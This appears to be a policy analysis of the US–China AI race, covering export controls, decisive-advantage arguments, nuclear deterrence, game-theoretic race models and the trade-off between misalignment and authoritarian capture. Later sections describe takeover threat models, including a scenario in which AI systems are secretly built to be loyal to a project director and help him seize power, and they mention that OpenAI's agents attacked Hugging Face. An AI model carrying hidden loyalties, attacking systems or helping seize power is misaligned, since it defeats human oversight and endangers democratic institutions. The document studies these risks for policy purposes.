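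A second possibility is that the government doubts that superintelligence is near but is preparing in case it is. This describes Biden's memorandum better than most of Trump's policies. Biden's testers looked for signs that AI could automate its own development, and his government tried to keep chips scarce. Since June 2026 the Trump administration has added some precautions, including the cyber tests, the incident channel and the limits on rented chips, but these mostly address hacking, which is already a serious problem.

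Selling H200s is hard to explain as part of such a precaution. Suppose, for illustration, that officials valued a decisive lead at $10 trillion and thought the sales would raise the chance of losing it by only one percentage point. The expected loss would be $100 billion. With a 25% share of revenue, the government would need to approve $400 billion in sales to earn that much. The sales might have other benefits, such as weakening Huawei, but these would have to be very large. Officials who approved the sales probably thought that the danger was tiny, that the chips would hardly help China, or that a lead in AI would never be decisive.

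The third possibility, that the government believes in a race to superintelligence, fits some officials better than the policy as a whole. Bessent's warning about a Chinese lead, his department's role in the rule on rented chips, and Clayton's remarks about being first all suggest such a belief. But a government that shared it would have strong reasons to refuse H200 licences, help laboratories keep out Chinese spies, and find out how quickly unreleased models were improving. The Trump administration has allowed the sales, and its June order lets companies decide whether to show officials their models.

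Actions don't reveal beliefs perfectly. Trump could expect superintelligence and still approve the sales because Nvidia persuaded him that they would help America. Officials may also be working on plans they can't make public. The Force's report should be better evidence than the new name. If the report recommended monitoring automated AI research inside laboratories, for example, that would suggest the Force took an intelligence explosion seriously.

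### Aschenbrenner's political forecasts

In 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that officials would eventually accept his view of superintelligence and start a government project. So far they have used some of his language but adopted little of his plan.

| Forecast | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| An American AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | No AGI project, though the Genesis Mission uses AI for science |
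| A merger of the leading laboratories | A voluntary accord between companies that still compete |
| Trillions of dollars from Congress for chips and power | No such spending |
| A secure site for the core researchers | Researchers still at private companies |
| A coalition of democracies developing AGI together | Mostly separate commercial deals |

Dubach compared the essay with events up to 21 May 2026. He found that most of its technical and industrial forecasts, such as growing demand for electricity, were coming true, but most of its political ones weren't. In 2024 Aschenbrenner asked, "Would you do the Manhattan Project in the UAE?" and expected people to answer no. In November 2025 the Trump administration approved the sale of 70,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Dubach gave Aschenbrenner partial credit because defence contracts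 with AI companies were expanding, which resembled the contractor relationship Aschenbrenner had expected.

Dubach concludes that Aschenbrenner's method works for steady trends, such as those in computing power, but works badly for elections and alliances. This is plausible but slightly unfair, because many of the political deadlines are later than the technical ones. The November rule also reversed part of the loosening of export controls that Dubach had counted against Aschenbrenner.

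Events since May are a better test because they resemble the shocks that Aschenbrenner thought might force the government to act. In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and in November the scandal over an alleged spy reached the head of Nvidia, though not a laboratory. The government responded with a voluntary accord, a task force and limits on rented chips, but did not take over the laboratories or try to merge them.

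This weakens his forecast but doesn't refute it. In his example of the atomic bomb, 28 months passed between Einstein's letter and the full-scale American effort. The same delay after the attack on Hugging Face would end in November 2028, within the period he predicted.

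## Would the first superintelligence give a decisive advantage?

Aschenbrenner thinks the first country to build superintelligence could dominate all the others, and his argument for racing China depends on this premise. American officials have mostly not acted as if it were true. The premise combines three claims: the leader in AI research pulls further ahead of its rivals, it turns its better AI into military or economic power, and it does so before they can respond. Even if the first claim is true, the leader might have too few factories to make full use of its AI, or it might gain power slowly enough for a rival to prepare.

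### What a four-month lead is worth

Suppose a laboratory builds an AI system that makes its research ten times as fast, and its nearest rival is four months from building the same system. In those four months, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 40 months at the old pace. If the rival gets no faster in the meantime, it will be 40 months behind, measured at the old pace, when it finishes its own system.

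The rival is still only four months behind in calendar time, though. Once it also works ten times as fast, it reaches each new level of ability four months after the leader did, so the leader has about four months to use any new ability alone, unless it can slow the rival down. If research later returned to its old speed, the gap would shrink back to four months of progress at that speed.

Changing the assumptions shrinks the gap of 40 months considerably.

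| Change to the example | Leader's advantage, in months of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| A tenth of the leader's research can't go any faster | 21 |
| Weaker AI already makes the rival three times as fast | 13 |
| Both of these | 7 |
| The rival steals the newest system and gets it running in a month | 10 |

If a tenth of the leader's research time went to experiments that can't be sped up, its work would speed up only 5.3-fold. A rival whose AI makes it three times as fast can do four months of work in 40 days, which gives the leader less time to get ahead.

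Nobody knows how much of a lead would survive copying. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) assumes for simplicity that a quarter of the leader's extra software progress would last. In the original example, the leader makes 36 months more progress than its rival, so it would keep nine of those months. Added to its original four-month lead, that makes a lead of 13 months.

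Chip factories also take 2.5 to 6.5 years to build, and data centres 1.25 to 5.5 years, according to Sytsma. If the leader designed a much better chip in its first week, the rival would probably have a similar design before the leader had built a new factory to make it. Better algorithms and hacking tools can run on chips the leader already owns, so a short lead helps most in software.

### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

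A country can deter a much stronger enemy if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack for it to strike back. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed whether AI might let an attacker prevent this by destroying all the weapons, disabling the systems that leaders use to order a launch, or shooting down the missiles. They doubt that AI will make an attacker confident enough to try, though they stress how uncertain this is.

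Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar barely works in seawater, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could combine faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for wakes. But the attacker would need an enormous number of sensors and underwater drones, and the defender could jam their signals or play recordings of submarines as decoys. Finding nearly all the submarines wouldn't be enough, because a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads.

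AI is better suited to finding the trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles. It can search huge numbers of satellite images and greatly reduce the area an attacker has to bomb. Even without equally good AI, the defender can respond by hanging netting over roads, building dummy trucks or driving the real ones faster.

To protect the United States from a large attack, missile defences would have to track hundreds of missiles flying at 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them in less than half an hour. Decoys are often much cheaper than interceptors. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop an arsenal the size of North Korea's, but not Russia's. Even perfect missile defences wouldn't stop a nuclear torpedo or a bomb smuggled into a city.

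Winter-Levy thinks AI could do the most damage to command systems through hacking. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, but malicious software might still delay an order to launch. Countries have also prepared for launch orders failing to arrive. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system to retaliate automatically if an attack killed its leaders. An attacker can't test its software on the real networks, because the test might look like the start of a war.

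All these attacks would have to succeed almost perfectly at the same time. If an attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 submarines and trucks, it would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all. A breakthrough that revealed every weapon would improve those odds, but a president would have to trust it without a full test.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could still make a disarming attack possible. He expects AI-assisted research to help a country design and build the means to destroy silos, mobile launchers and submarines, as he explains in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*

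The disagreement depends heavily on how much time the defender has to adapt. From the 1960s to the 1980s, while the Soviet Union was slow to respond, the United States became good at tracking its submarines, but never good enough to disarm it. Lalwani accepts that very fast progress in AI "could really change the calculus". But faster research wouldn't immediately fill the oceans with sensors or produce thousands of interceptors, whereas a defender could put up netting within days. A four-month lead therefore seems too short for any attack that requires a lot of new equipment, though hacking is harder to rule out.

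AI may also help countries hide their weapons. RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that AI could improve military deception and become a "fog of war machine", according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. Geist also contributed to a RAND report by Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026), which compares AI's effects on hiding and finding forces. Burdette (2026), from the MIT Security Studies Program, quotes the report's advice to American forces, which includes using AI to support deception and large numbers of weapons.

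AI could make nuclear war more likely without giving anyone a decisive advantage. Government Executive (2018) describes RAND workshops on what might happen if AI helped one country target another's nuclear weapons. The threatened country might build more weapons or strike first. A commentary from LawAI, which studies law and AI, gives reasons against racing whether or not AGI undermines nuclear deterrence. The winner won't rule the world if deterrence survives. If it doesn't, countries will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate, which endangers everyone whoever wins.

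### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might be able to dominate the world without attacking anyone, if its economy became large enough. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explores this possibility, in what its author calls a speculative argument. When two economies grow by the same percentage each year, their relative sizes stay the same. AGI and robots might change this because a country could use its output to create more workers, who would produce still more output. Forethought illustrates the effect with the formula

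Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t),

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, Y(t) is its output after *t* years, and *k* is a constant. In this model, a country's growth rate is *k* times its current output, so larger economies grow faster.

For example, suppose two groups of countries start with outputs of 60 and 40, and *k* is 0.0005. At first they grow at 3% and 2% a year. After 30 years their outputs are 600 and 100, so the larger group's share has risen from 60% to 86%. Three years later it is 98%. The formula soon gives an infinite output, so it can't describe an economy forever. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth greatly.

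A country can't outgrow the rest of the world in this way if the other countries trade with one another and together have a larger economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so it would first have to raise its share above half. Forethought thinks a rise comparable to Britain's during the industrial revolution might bring the US share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. Cutting off trade with everyone else would hurt them, since no country makes everything it needs to produce advanced chips, but they might accept a few bad years in return for lasting dominance.

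Forethought considers copying the most serious problem with this argument. If American AI could tell German workers how to build better robots in their existing factories, American companies would compete to sell this advice, and many of the new robots would be in Germany. To prevent technology from spreading this way, the American government would have to block profitable sales abroad as well as spying. Forethought thinks this would require a large, coordinated effort, most likely by the United States and its allies against authoritarian countries.

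In an online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one reader replies that spying and copying happen at human speed. If an intelligence explosion made research much faster, stolen technology might be out of date before anyone could use it. A head start of years, or perhaps months, could then be enough for a decisive advantage. But a rival with good AI might copy faster than people can.

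Sytsma uses a different model to study how long such a lead might last. He gives one group of countries a head start of 3 to 24 months, then simulates 20 years of competition under thousands of combinations of assumptions. The follower catches up in about a fifth of the simulations. In 39% to 62% of them, depending partly on the length of the head start, the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's.

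These percentages depend on the assumptions Sytsma chose to test, so they aren't forecasts. One of those assumptions is whether a lead in technology widens by itself, as it might in an intelligence explosion. It widens in about five-eighths of the range he uses, and a different range could have produced far fewer extreme results.

The simulations are more useful for showing how a lead could last. In 96% of those that reached a hundredfold gap, technology improved faster as the leader got further ahead. In nearly all the others, the leader spent its extra income on more computing power, ran more AI and learned from using it. A country could therefore gain a lasting economic lead without an intelligence explosion.

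Even with an explosion, reaching the hundredfold gap took about ten years on average. Rivals would probably notice and respond long before then. But Sytsma finds that waiting hurts the follower's chances. He tests a response in which the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and slows the leader's research once the leader is five times as rich. Medium-strength restrictions prevent the hundredfold gap in 68% of the simulations without an explosion but only 6% of those with one. Neither he nor Forethought models a military response, which a country with nuclear weapons could still threaten.

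### Being first or using AI widely

"Diffusion" can mean a technology's spread to rivals, which can reduce a lead, or its spread through a country's own economy, which can make that country stronger. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe have studied how general-purpose technologies such as electricity change military power. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) uses Ding and Dafoe's work to argue that if AI advances gradually, a country can remain competitive without being at the frontier, because it can adopt technology developed elsewhere.

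An opinion article in The Cipher Brief applies a similar argument to armies. It says the American military needs reliable models for particular tasks more than the newest model, and can take over a year to certify one. If the United States had a four-month lead, China could have an equally good model before American forces had approved theirs. The article adds that China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, which suggests China could put AI to work in factories quickly.

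Adoption might matter less if a superintelligence could do much of the work itself, such as rewriting old software and redesigning factories. Someone would still have to decide whether to trust it with weapons. A government could shorten its tests to benefit from a lead, but then it would be more likely to miss signs of misalignment.

### The Manhattan Trap

The case against a decisive advantage is strongest for short leads and for abilities that require a lot of new equipment. It doesn't rule out a decisive attack through hacking, or a lead that grows large over several years. Katzke and Futerman therefore ask whether racing would make sense even if superintelligence let its first owner defeat any other country. They also assume that governments know this and care most about survival, and conclude that a race would be extremely dangerous.

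Katzke and Futerman, like Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, think a rival might attack the project before it succeeds. If the rival can steal the technology, the leader loses its advantage, but if theft is impossible, the rival has more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which countries that had fallen behind regularly started direct conflicts. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

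Katzke and Futerman argue that a country can race without a serious risk of war only if its rival doesn't understand what superintelligence can do, doesn't know how close the leader is, or expects to win. In the first case, they argue, the rival isn't racing, so the leader needn't race either. They think the second is unlikely because a large project would be too hard to hide. In the third, if both countries expect to win, they argue that the race must be so close that neither can spare time for safety.

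The argument about an unaware rival is the weakest of these. A government might want to build up its lead before the rival notices, but that plan could fail because visible American progress would help alert China, as Aschenbrenner expects.

A race would also increase the risk of losing control. To defeat every army and every other AI system, an AI would probably have to improve extremely fast. That would leave little time for safety work, and competition would encourage developers to skimp on it. Sytsma's simulations suggest that a lead could also become decisive more slowly. Katzke and Futerman consider this less likely, because rivals would notice and either copy the technology or intervene.

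Even if the winner avoided war and kept control of its AI, the few people in charge could use it against opponents at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an American victory could destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect.

A project has to overcome all three dangers to succeed. If it had an 80% chance of getting past each one, given that it had survived the earlier ones, its overall chance would be only 51%.

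### If someone will race anyway

The best reply to the Manhattan Trap is that one country's restraint may not prevent a race. Katzke and Futerman give a good example themselves. Suppose the United States is about to build a superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which would either escape control or put the United States at China's mercy. A government that considers these outcomes equally bad will go ahead, because going ahead carries the smaller risk.

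But an agreement could reduce the 20% chance of a Chinese project. If inspections cut it to 5%, the United States would be better off stopping. The example also leaves out some risks of going ahead, including war and the loss of democracy at home. If these added more than ten percentage points, stopping would be better even without an agreement.

Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back if it believed the other would do the same. For example, both countries get 10 if they hold back and 1 if they race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual way, the table in *The Manhattan Trap* reverses these last two numbers, which would make holding back the best choice whatever the other country did.) If *p* is the probability that the other country holds back, holding back is worth 10*p*, while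 racing is worth

2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*.

Holding back is better if *p* is above about 11%, so inspections wouldn't have to be perfect. But this depends on the assumed payoffs. If racing alone were worth 12, each country would do better by racing, whatever the other did. This would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race even though both would prefer that neither did.

Someone who believes superintelligence would be decisive would also give the country that holds back alone a score below 0. If that score were −50 and the others stayed the same, a country would need to be at least 86% confident that the other would hold back too. If a race were almost as bad, at −40 for each country, the required confidence would fall to about 56%. Katzke and Futerman are right that the dangers of racing make cooperation more attractive, but the danger of being the only country to hold back makes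 trust harder.

Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could provide enough of that trust. Inspections often fail because they reveal military secrets, or because civilian and military uses of a technology look alike. But they argue that superintelligence would require giant data centres that are easy to distinguish from most civilian ones, so inspectors could check them without learning much else. They acknowledge that better algorithms could make this harder. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to agree to a moratorium on superintelligence.

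These arguments treat each country as a single player, but private companies are doing most of the racing. A company can gain customers and investors by moving faster, even when both governments would prefer to slow down. The United States would need a way to make American companies comply before it could promise China that it would hold back.

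## Authoritarian capture or loss of control: which risk weighs more

A government that expects superintelligence within years has to weigh the risk of losing control of its AI if it hurries against the risk that an authoritarian rival gets there first if it waits. In his September essay, Amodei called it reckless to build AI too fast but warned that not building it could leave it to authoritarian powers. The table compares the main cases on the five premises from the first section.

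| Case | Is superintelligence decisive? | Will China compete? | Would time help alignment? | How bad is capture? | Can agreements hold? | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Yes, perhaps with a lead of months | Assume so | Yes, perhaps six months at the critical point | Possibly permanent dictatorship | Only once the US is clearly winning | Government project |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Yes | Yes, and it would sabotage a rival's bid | Yes, if research goes slowly | It threatens every rival's survival | Yes, backed by threats | Deterrence |
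| AI Futures Project | Yes | Yes, but it lacks chips | Yes, over many years | Very bad, at home too | Yes, with verification | Pause, then a deal with China |
| MIRI | Yes, but nobody would control it | Yes, and it would lose control too | Yes, perhaps over decades | Less urgent than extinction | Yes, with inspections and force | Halt |
| Amodei in late 2026 | Probably | Yes | Yes, an extra year or two | A grave danger | Partly | Pacing within the lead |
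| Trump administration | Mostly a contest for markets and military strength | Yes | Trump dismisses the danger | Losing to China is unacceptable | "Minimum guardrails" | Promote American AI |

The first five cases support different policies but share the premises that superintelligence would bring overwhelming power and that extra time would help with alignment. They differ on how much time alignment needs and whether China would keep an agreement.

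### An illustrative model

A simple model shows how the two risks can decide the policy. Let *m* be the chance of a misalignment catastrophe, which counts as a loss of 1. Let *w* be the chance that an authoritarian rival wins if there is no catastrophe, and *a* how bad that would be by comparison. The expected loss is

*m* + (1 − *m*) × *w* × *a*.

The first section's example added the two risks together. In this one, capture matters only if people have first avoided a catastrophe. The numbers are again invented.

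Suppose capture is half as bad as a catastrophe, so *a* is 0.5. The rival has a 10% chance of winning if the leader races and a 30% chance if the leader slows down alone. Slowing down halves the chance of a catastrophe. If both countries slow down, the rival's chance of winning stays at 10%.

| Chance of catastrophe | Loss from racing | Loss from slowing alone | Loss from slowing together |
|---|---|---|---|
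| 10% when racing, 5% when slowing | 0.145 | 0.1925 | 0.0975 |
| 40% when racing, 20% when slowing | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

The first figure, for example, is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.145. Racing is better than slowing alone in the first row and worse in the second, although both rows treat capture as equally bad. Slowing together is best in both rows if the agreement holds.

With these inputs, slowing alone becomes better than racing once the chance of catastrophe from racing exceeds about 19%. This threshold rises with *a*, from about 4% if capture is a tenth as bad as a catastrophe to 36% if they are equally bad. Two people who disagree within this range about how bad capture is would still both choose racing if they both put the risk at 2%, and slowing if they both put it at 50%.

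### How likely is a catastrophe, and would time help?

Estimates of *m* fall on both sides of these thresholds. MIRI expects extinction by default, but most AI researchers in the 2023 survey that its researchers cite put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10%. At the other extreme from MIRI, Trump has called safety warnings a "sick conspiracy", according to Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’*.

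Some of this disagreement arises because people are judging the risk under different conditions. Amodei thinks developers can make the risks very small if they make the right choices, while *Superintelligence Strategy* describes loss of control as the likely result of fully automated research at top speed. Both could be right if, for example, the risk were 60% in a race and 2% with enough care. Using the model requires both figures, but the survey gives only one. None of these estimates comes from counting past cases, since nobody has built a superintelligence.

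The benefit of slowing down is just as uncertain. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how alignment can fail, but what researchers learn from them may not be enough to control much more capable ones.

In the 40% case, a country slowing down alone would do better than racing if it reduced the risk to below about 33%, a fairly modest improvement. In the 10% case, even eliminating the risk wouldn't be enough, because the loss from capture alone would be 0.15, slightly more than the total loss from racing.

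Halving the risk may also be too optimistic if only one country slows down, because the other could cause the catastrophe instead. As 80,000 Hours points out, whatever is dangerous about the best American AI today will probably be true of Chinese AI soon, since Chinese models are only about half a year behind. American laboratories could share what they learn from being careful, but they can't make a Chinese laboratory safe if it is careless.

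### Racing to the precipice

The model also treats *m* as independent of how badly each side wants to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows why *m* probably does depend on this. In that paper's model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

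A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*. Armstrong and his co-authors call *e* "enmity", and it has the same role as *a* in the expected-loss model. If *e* is 1, the team considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cost is a higher risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance at

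*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. More enmity or more teams therefore mean less safety. A larger *μ* means more safety, because skill then counts for more than cutting corners.

With *μ* = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
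| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Doubling the enmity between two teams that know nothing about their own or each other's skill raises the chance of disaster from zero to 50%. Someone who considers a Chinese victory almost as bad as extinction should therefore expect a more dangerous race, especially if Chinese leaders feel the same way about an American victory. In the expected-loss model, raising *a* would then also raise *m*, so it would strengthen the case for racing less than it first appears to.

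Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that a race is more dangerous when the teams know each other's skill, because the leader is then only as careful as its margin over the second team allows. This is a problem for pacing, since embedded evaluators and published test results would show competitors how close they are. But Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes it hard to reach an agreement.

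The model isn't based on data, and it assumes that cutting corners always helps a team win. In 2026 accidents set OpenAI back by weeks or months, which gives even a selfish company some reason to be careful. However, most Americans wouldn't care much whether OpenAI or Anthropic built superintelligence first, but each company could lose most of its business to the other, so enmity between companies could be high even if *a* were low for everyone else.

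### Is permanent tyranny nearly as bad as extinction?

The harm from capture depends partly on how long it lasts. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns of an "unshakable totalitarian regime", and Anthropic describes a future in which authoritarian governments set the rules for AI and use the best models to automate repression. If such a regime were permanent, people could never choose a different kind of society. Extinction would also make that choice impossible, which is the best argument for an *a* close to 1.

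But people would still be alive, and some might live well. The regime might also treat other countries better than its critics expect. Even Aschenbrenner allows in *Situational Awareness* that a Chinese government with superintelligence might leave other countries alone, although he wouldn't rely on it. Suppose a victorious regime has a 40% chance of becoming permanent and otherwise falls or reforms. If permanence is 0.9 times as bad as extinction and a temporary regime 0.1 times as bad, then *a* is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. Someone with the same moral values who thought permanence almost certain would get about 0.9.

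Someone could also think capture worse than extinction, for example because a permanent regime might torture people on a huge scale. In the 40% case, racing is better than slowing alone only for someone who puts *a* above about 1.1. Few arguments for racing include a claim that strong. The investor Marc Andreessen comes close when he calls Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI", as quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. But he could believe this without thinking capture worse than extinction, if he thought extinction very unlikely.

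Transformer also reports that Alexandr Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Trump that America "Must Win the AI War". Two months later he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns against trying to win superintelligence outright. The two positions are compatible, since the paper supports competition over chips and military AI, but they show that "winning" can mean very different things.

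### Seizing power at home

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains how a few people, or even one, could use AI to take over an established democracy. If AI could replace soldiers and officials, the plotters wouldn't need to win them over. They also wouldn't have to automate the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when their leaders could keep other forces from intervening.

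Forethought describes three ways authoritarian capture could happen. A head of state could insist that military AI obey his orders, with no clear rule for handling illegal ones. The head of an AI company could make its systems secretly loyal to him, then have them build the same loyalty into every later generation, including those sold to the army. Or a small group could keep the best systems for itself and use them to plan a takeover, hack military robots or design new weapons.

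These dangers add to one another. In a hypothetical scenario from Forethought, the American government merges frontier AI development into a single project in 2030. Its director gradually replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and has them build the same loyalty secretly into the systems they design. Nobody outside the project has AI good enough to detect it. When the president escalates a conflict with a foreign power, the director's robots surround the White House. The scenario includes no estimate of how likely this is, and today it would be very difficult to hide such a loyalty in a well-known model. Researchers have demonstrated only fairly simple versions of models that conceal their aims.

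Solving alignment wouldn't remove the danger of a coup, because an AI that obeys its developers perfectly is also the most useful kind for staging one. If the plotters' AI were secretly misaligned, they might take power and then lose it to the AI.

The model can include this risk. If *h* is the chance that someone seizes lasting power at home, and that would be as bad as capture by a foreign government, the expected loss becomes

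*m* + (1 − *m*) × (*w* + *h*) × *a*.

In the 10% case, racing loses its advantage over slowing down alone if it raises *h* by about 11 percentage points. Racing could raise *h* because safeguards against coups take time to develop, and a military that fears defeat may use new AI before anyone has tested whose orders the AI follows. Forethought recommends rules that stop AI from helping with coups, checks for hidden loyalties in AI systems, and buying military systems from several suppliers so that no one person commands enough of them to take over.

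Slowing down also carries this risk. Fist and colleagues warn that a new regulator could concentrate power in a few companies, for example if only those companies had permission to do advanced research. In *AI 2027*, the slowdown puts a handful of people in control of the strongest AI.

### One Western project or several?

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, because fewer competitors usually means a safer race. A merger would also leave fewer projects that could make a fatal mistake. If four projects each had an independent 5% chance of losing control, the chance of at least one losing control would be about 19%.

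Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) finds it unclear how merging Western projects would affect the race with China. Pooling chips could extend the American lead, but bureaucracy could slow the merged project. China might also respond by merging its own projects, perhaps more efficiently, or by blockading Taiwan to delay the American one. Even with a good lead, a government that had created the project to beat China might find it politically hard to stop at the critical moment.

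The effect on security is also uncertain. One project would have fewer systems to defend and better access to government help. It would also be a more valuable target, and China might attack it earlier, before its defences were ready. If the project grew larger than the separate companies combined would have been, it might have more people and buildings to protect.

Separate companies and a single project differ most clearly in how they affect power at home. Separate companies can expose one another's misconduct, and each has a commercial reason to sell its best AI widely. A single project would have neither check and would probably work more closely with the president. Congress could require it to share its models with other companies and accept outside supervision, but those rules would depend on politicians keeping them. Forethought therefore concludes that centralising is "probably net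 bad", but stresses its uncertainty. Its later work on coups similarly recommends that governments avoid centralisation unless they need it to reduce other risks.

The answer may change if the first project to build AGI could become something like a world government. In that case, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* favours a project led by several democratic governments over one run by a company or a single country. The governments would have fixed shares of the votes and only temporary authority. Countries outside the project would receive major benefits and assurances that it would respect their sovereignty. This arrangement would make it harder for one president or executive to take control, but it would also take longer to set up, which might be too long if superintelligence were only two years away.

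Aschenbrenner's case therefore requires a government project to lower the total risk of authoritarian capture, not only the risk of a Chinese victory. A project that reduced the chance of a Chinese victory by five percentage points but raised the chance of a coup by ten would increase the total risk.

### Is this weighting the main disagreement?

The moral comparison between tyranny and extinction explains less of the dispute than one might expect. In the 10% case, any of these changes would be enough to make slowing alone better than racing:

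| Input | Value in the example | Slowing alone is better if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Badness of capture, *a* | 0.5 | below 0.26 |
| Chance of catastrophe from racing, if slowing halves it | 10% | above 19% |
| Chance that the rival wins if the leader slows alone | 30% | below 20% |
| Chance that the winner can turn its lead into domination | 100% | below 51% |
| Extra chance of capture at home from racing | 0 | above about 11% |

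None of these changes is very large. But estimates of *m*, the chance of catastrophe, vary more than estimates of the other quantities, from almost zero to almost certain, and at either end the value of *a* hardly matters. If *m* is 95%, capture can add at most 0.05 to the loss, even if it is certain and as bad as extinction. If *m* is zero, racing is better for anyone who thinks capture would be bad at all.

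MIRI and Aschenbrenner could therefore agree completely about the danger of dictatorship and still recommend opposite policies, because they disagree mainly about how hard alignment is. Amodei's estimates probably fall between theirs, so he has to take both dangers seriously, which helps explain why he tries to slow down without giving up the lead.

The chance of losing the lead matters too. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that safety rules would affect America's lead so little that it isn't clear whether they would help or hurt. Someone who agreed, or accepted ChinaTalk's view that pacing would probably give up only part of the lead, could share Aschenbrenner's fear of China and still support America slowing down alone.

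The premise that the leader gains a decisive advantage can matter even more. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* says that no single AI threshold gives a country a decisive or permanent advantage. If that is right, the second term in the model is close to zero, and there is little reason to accept any added risk of catastrophe to come first. Noahpinion gives a reason to still worry about a large lead: a country with much better AI could break into another's banks and erase people's savings, and the victim's AI would be too weak to hack back. That would do severe harm, but it would not amount to world domination, and the victim might have other ways to retaliate.

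The two premises are also connected. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances. An AI strong enough to defeat every rival would probably be among the hardest to control. Someone who raises their estimate of the chance of domination should therefore raise *m* too, unless they have a separate reason to expect alignment to succeed.

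The Trump administration doesn't seem to have based its policy on weighing authoritarian capture against loss of control. Trump said "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto, but his government has mostly competed for markets and military strength.

The model also leaves out war, which is central to *Superintelligence Strategy*. In the 10% case, racing would be worse than slowing alone if it added a 6% chance of a war as bad as a misalignment catastrophe.

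Trust in agreements matters most to people with low estimates of *m*. Suppose a failed agreement has the same result as slowing alone. In the 10% case, a joint slowdown beats racing only if it has more than a 50% chance of holding. In the 40% case, it beats racing even if it is sure to fail, because slowing alone is already better than racing. If a cheater would have a 50% chance of winning, choosing a joint slowdown requires 75% confidence in the agreement in the 10% case, but still requires none in the 40% case.

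Opinions differ on how to build that trust. Noahpinion thinks China is more likely to cooperate if the United States is comfortably ahead, which is close to Aschenbrenner's view, while Lifland hopes that an American pause would show China that the United States is serious. Forethought suggests that once AI crosses agreed thresholds, the United States should pause frontier development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties. An agreement might limit only the most dangerous abilities, particularly AI research, and encourage others, such as forecasting, that could help people handle the risks. A month's pause would use up little of a six-month lead, but countries have rarely agreed on anything so difficult that quickly.

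Both governments would have to accept an agreement, so the one less worried about misalignment would largely decide how strong the inspections had to be. If American leaders put the danger at 40% and Chinese leaders put it at 10%, the Americans might sign almost any agreement, but the Chinese would still want good evidence that the Americans were complying.
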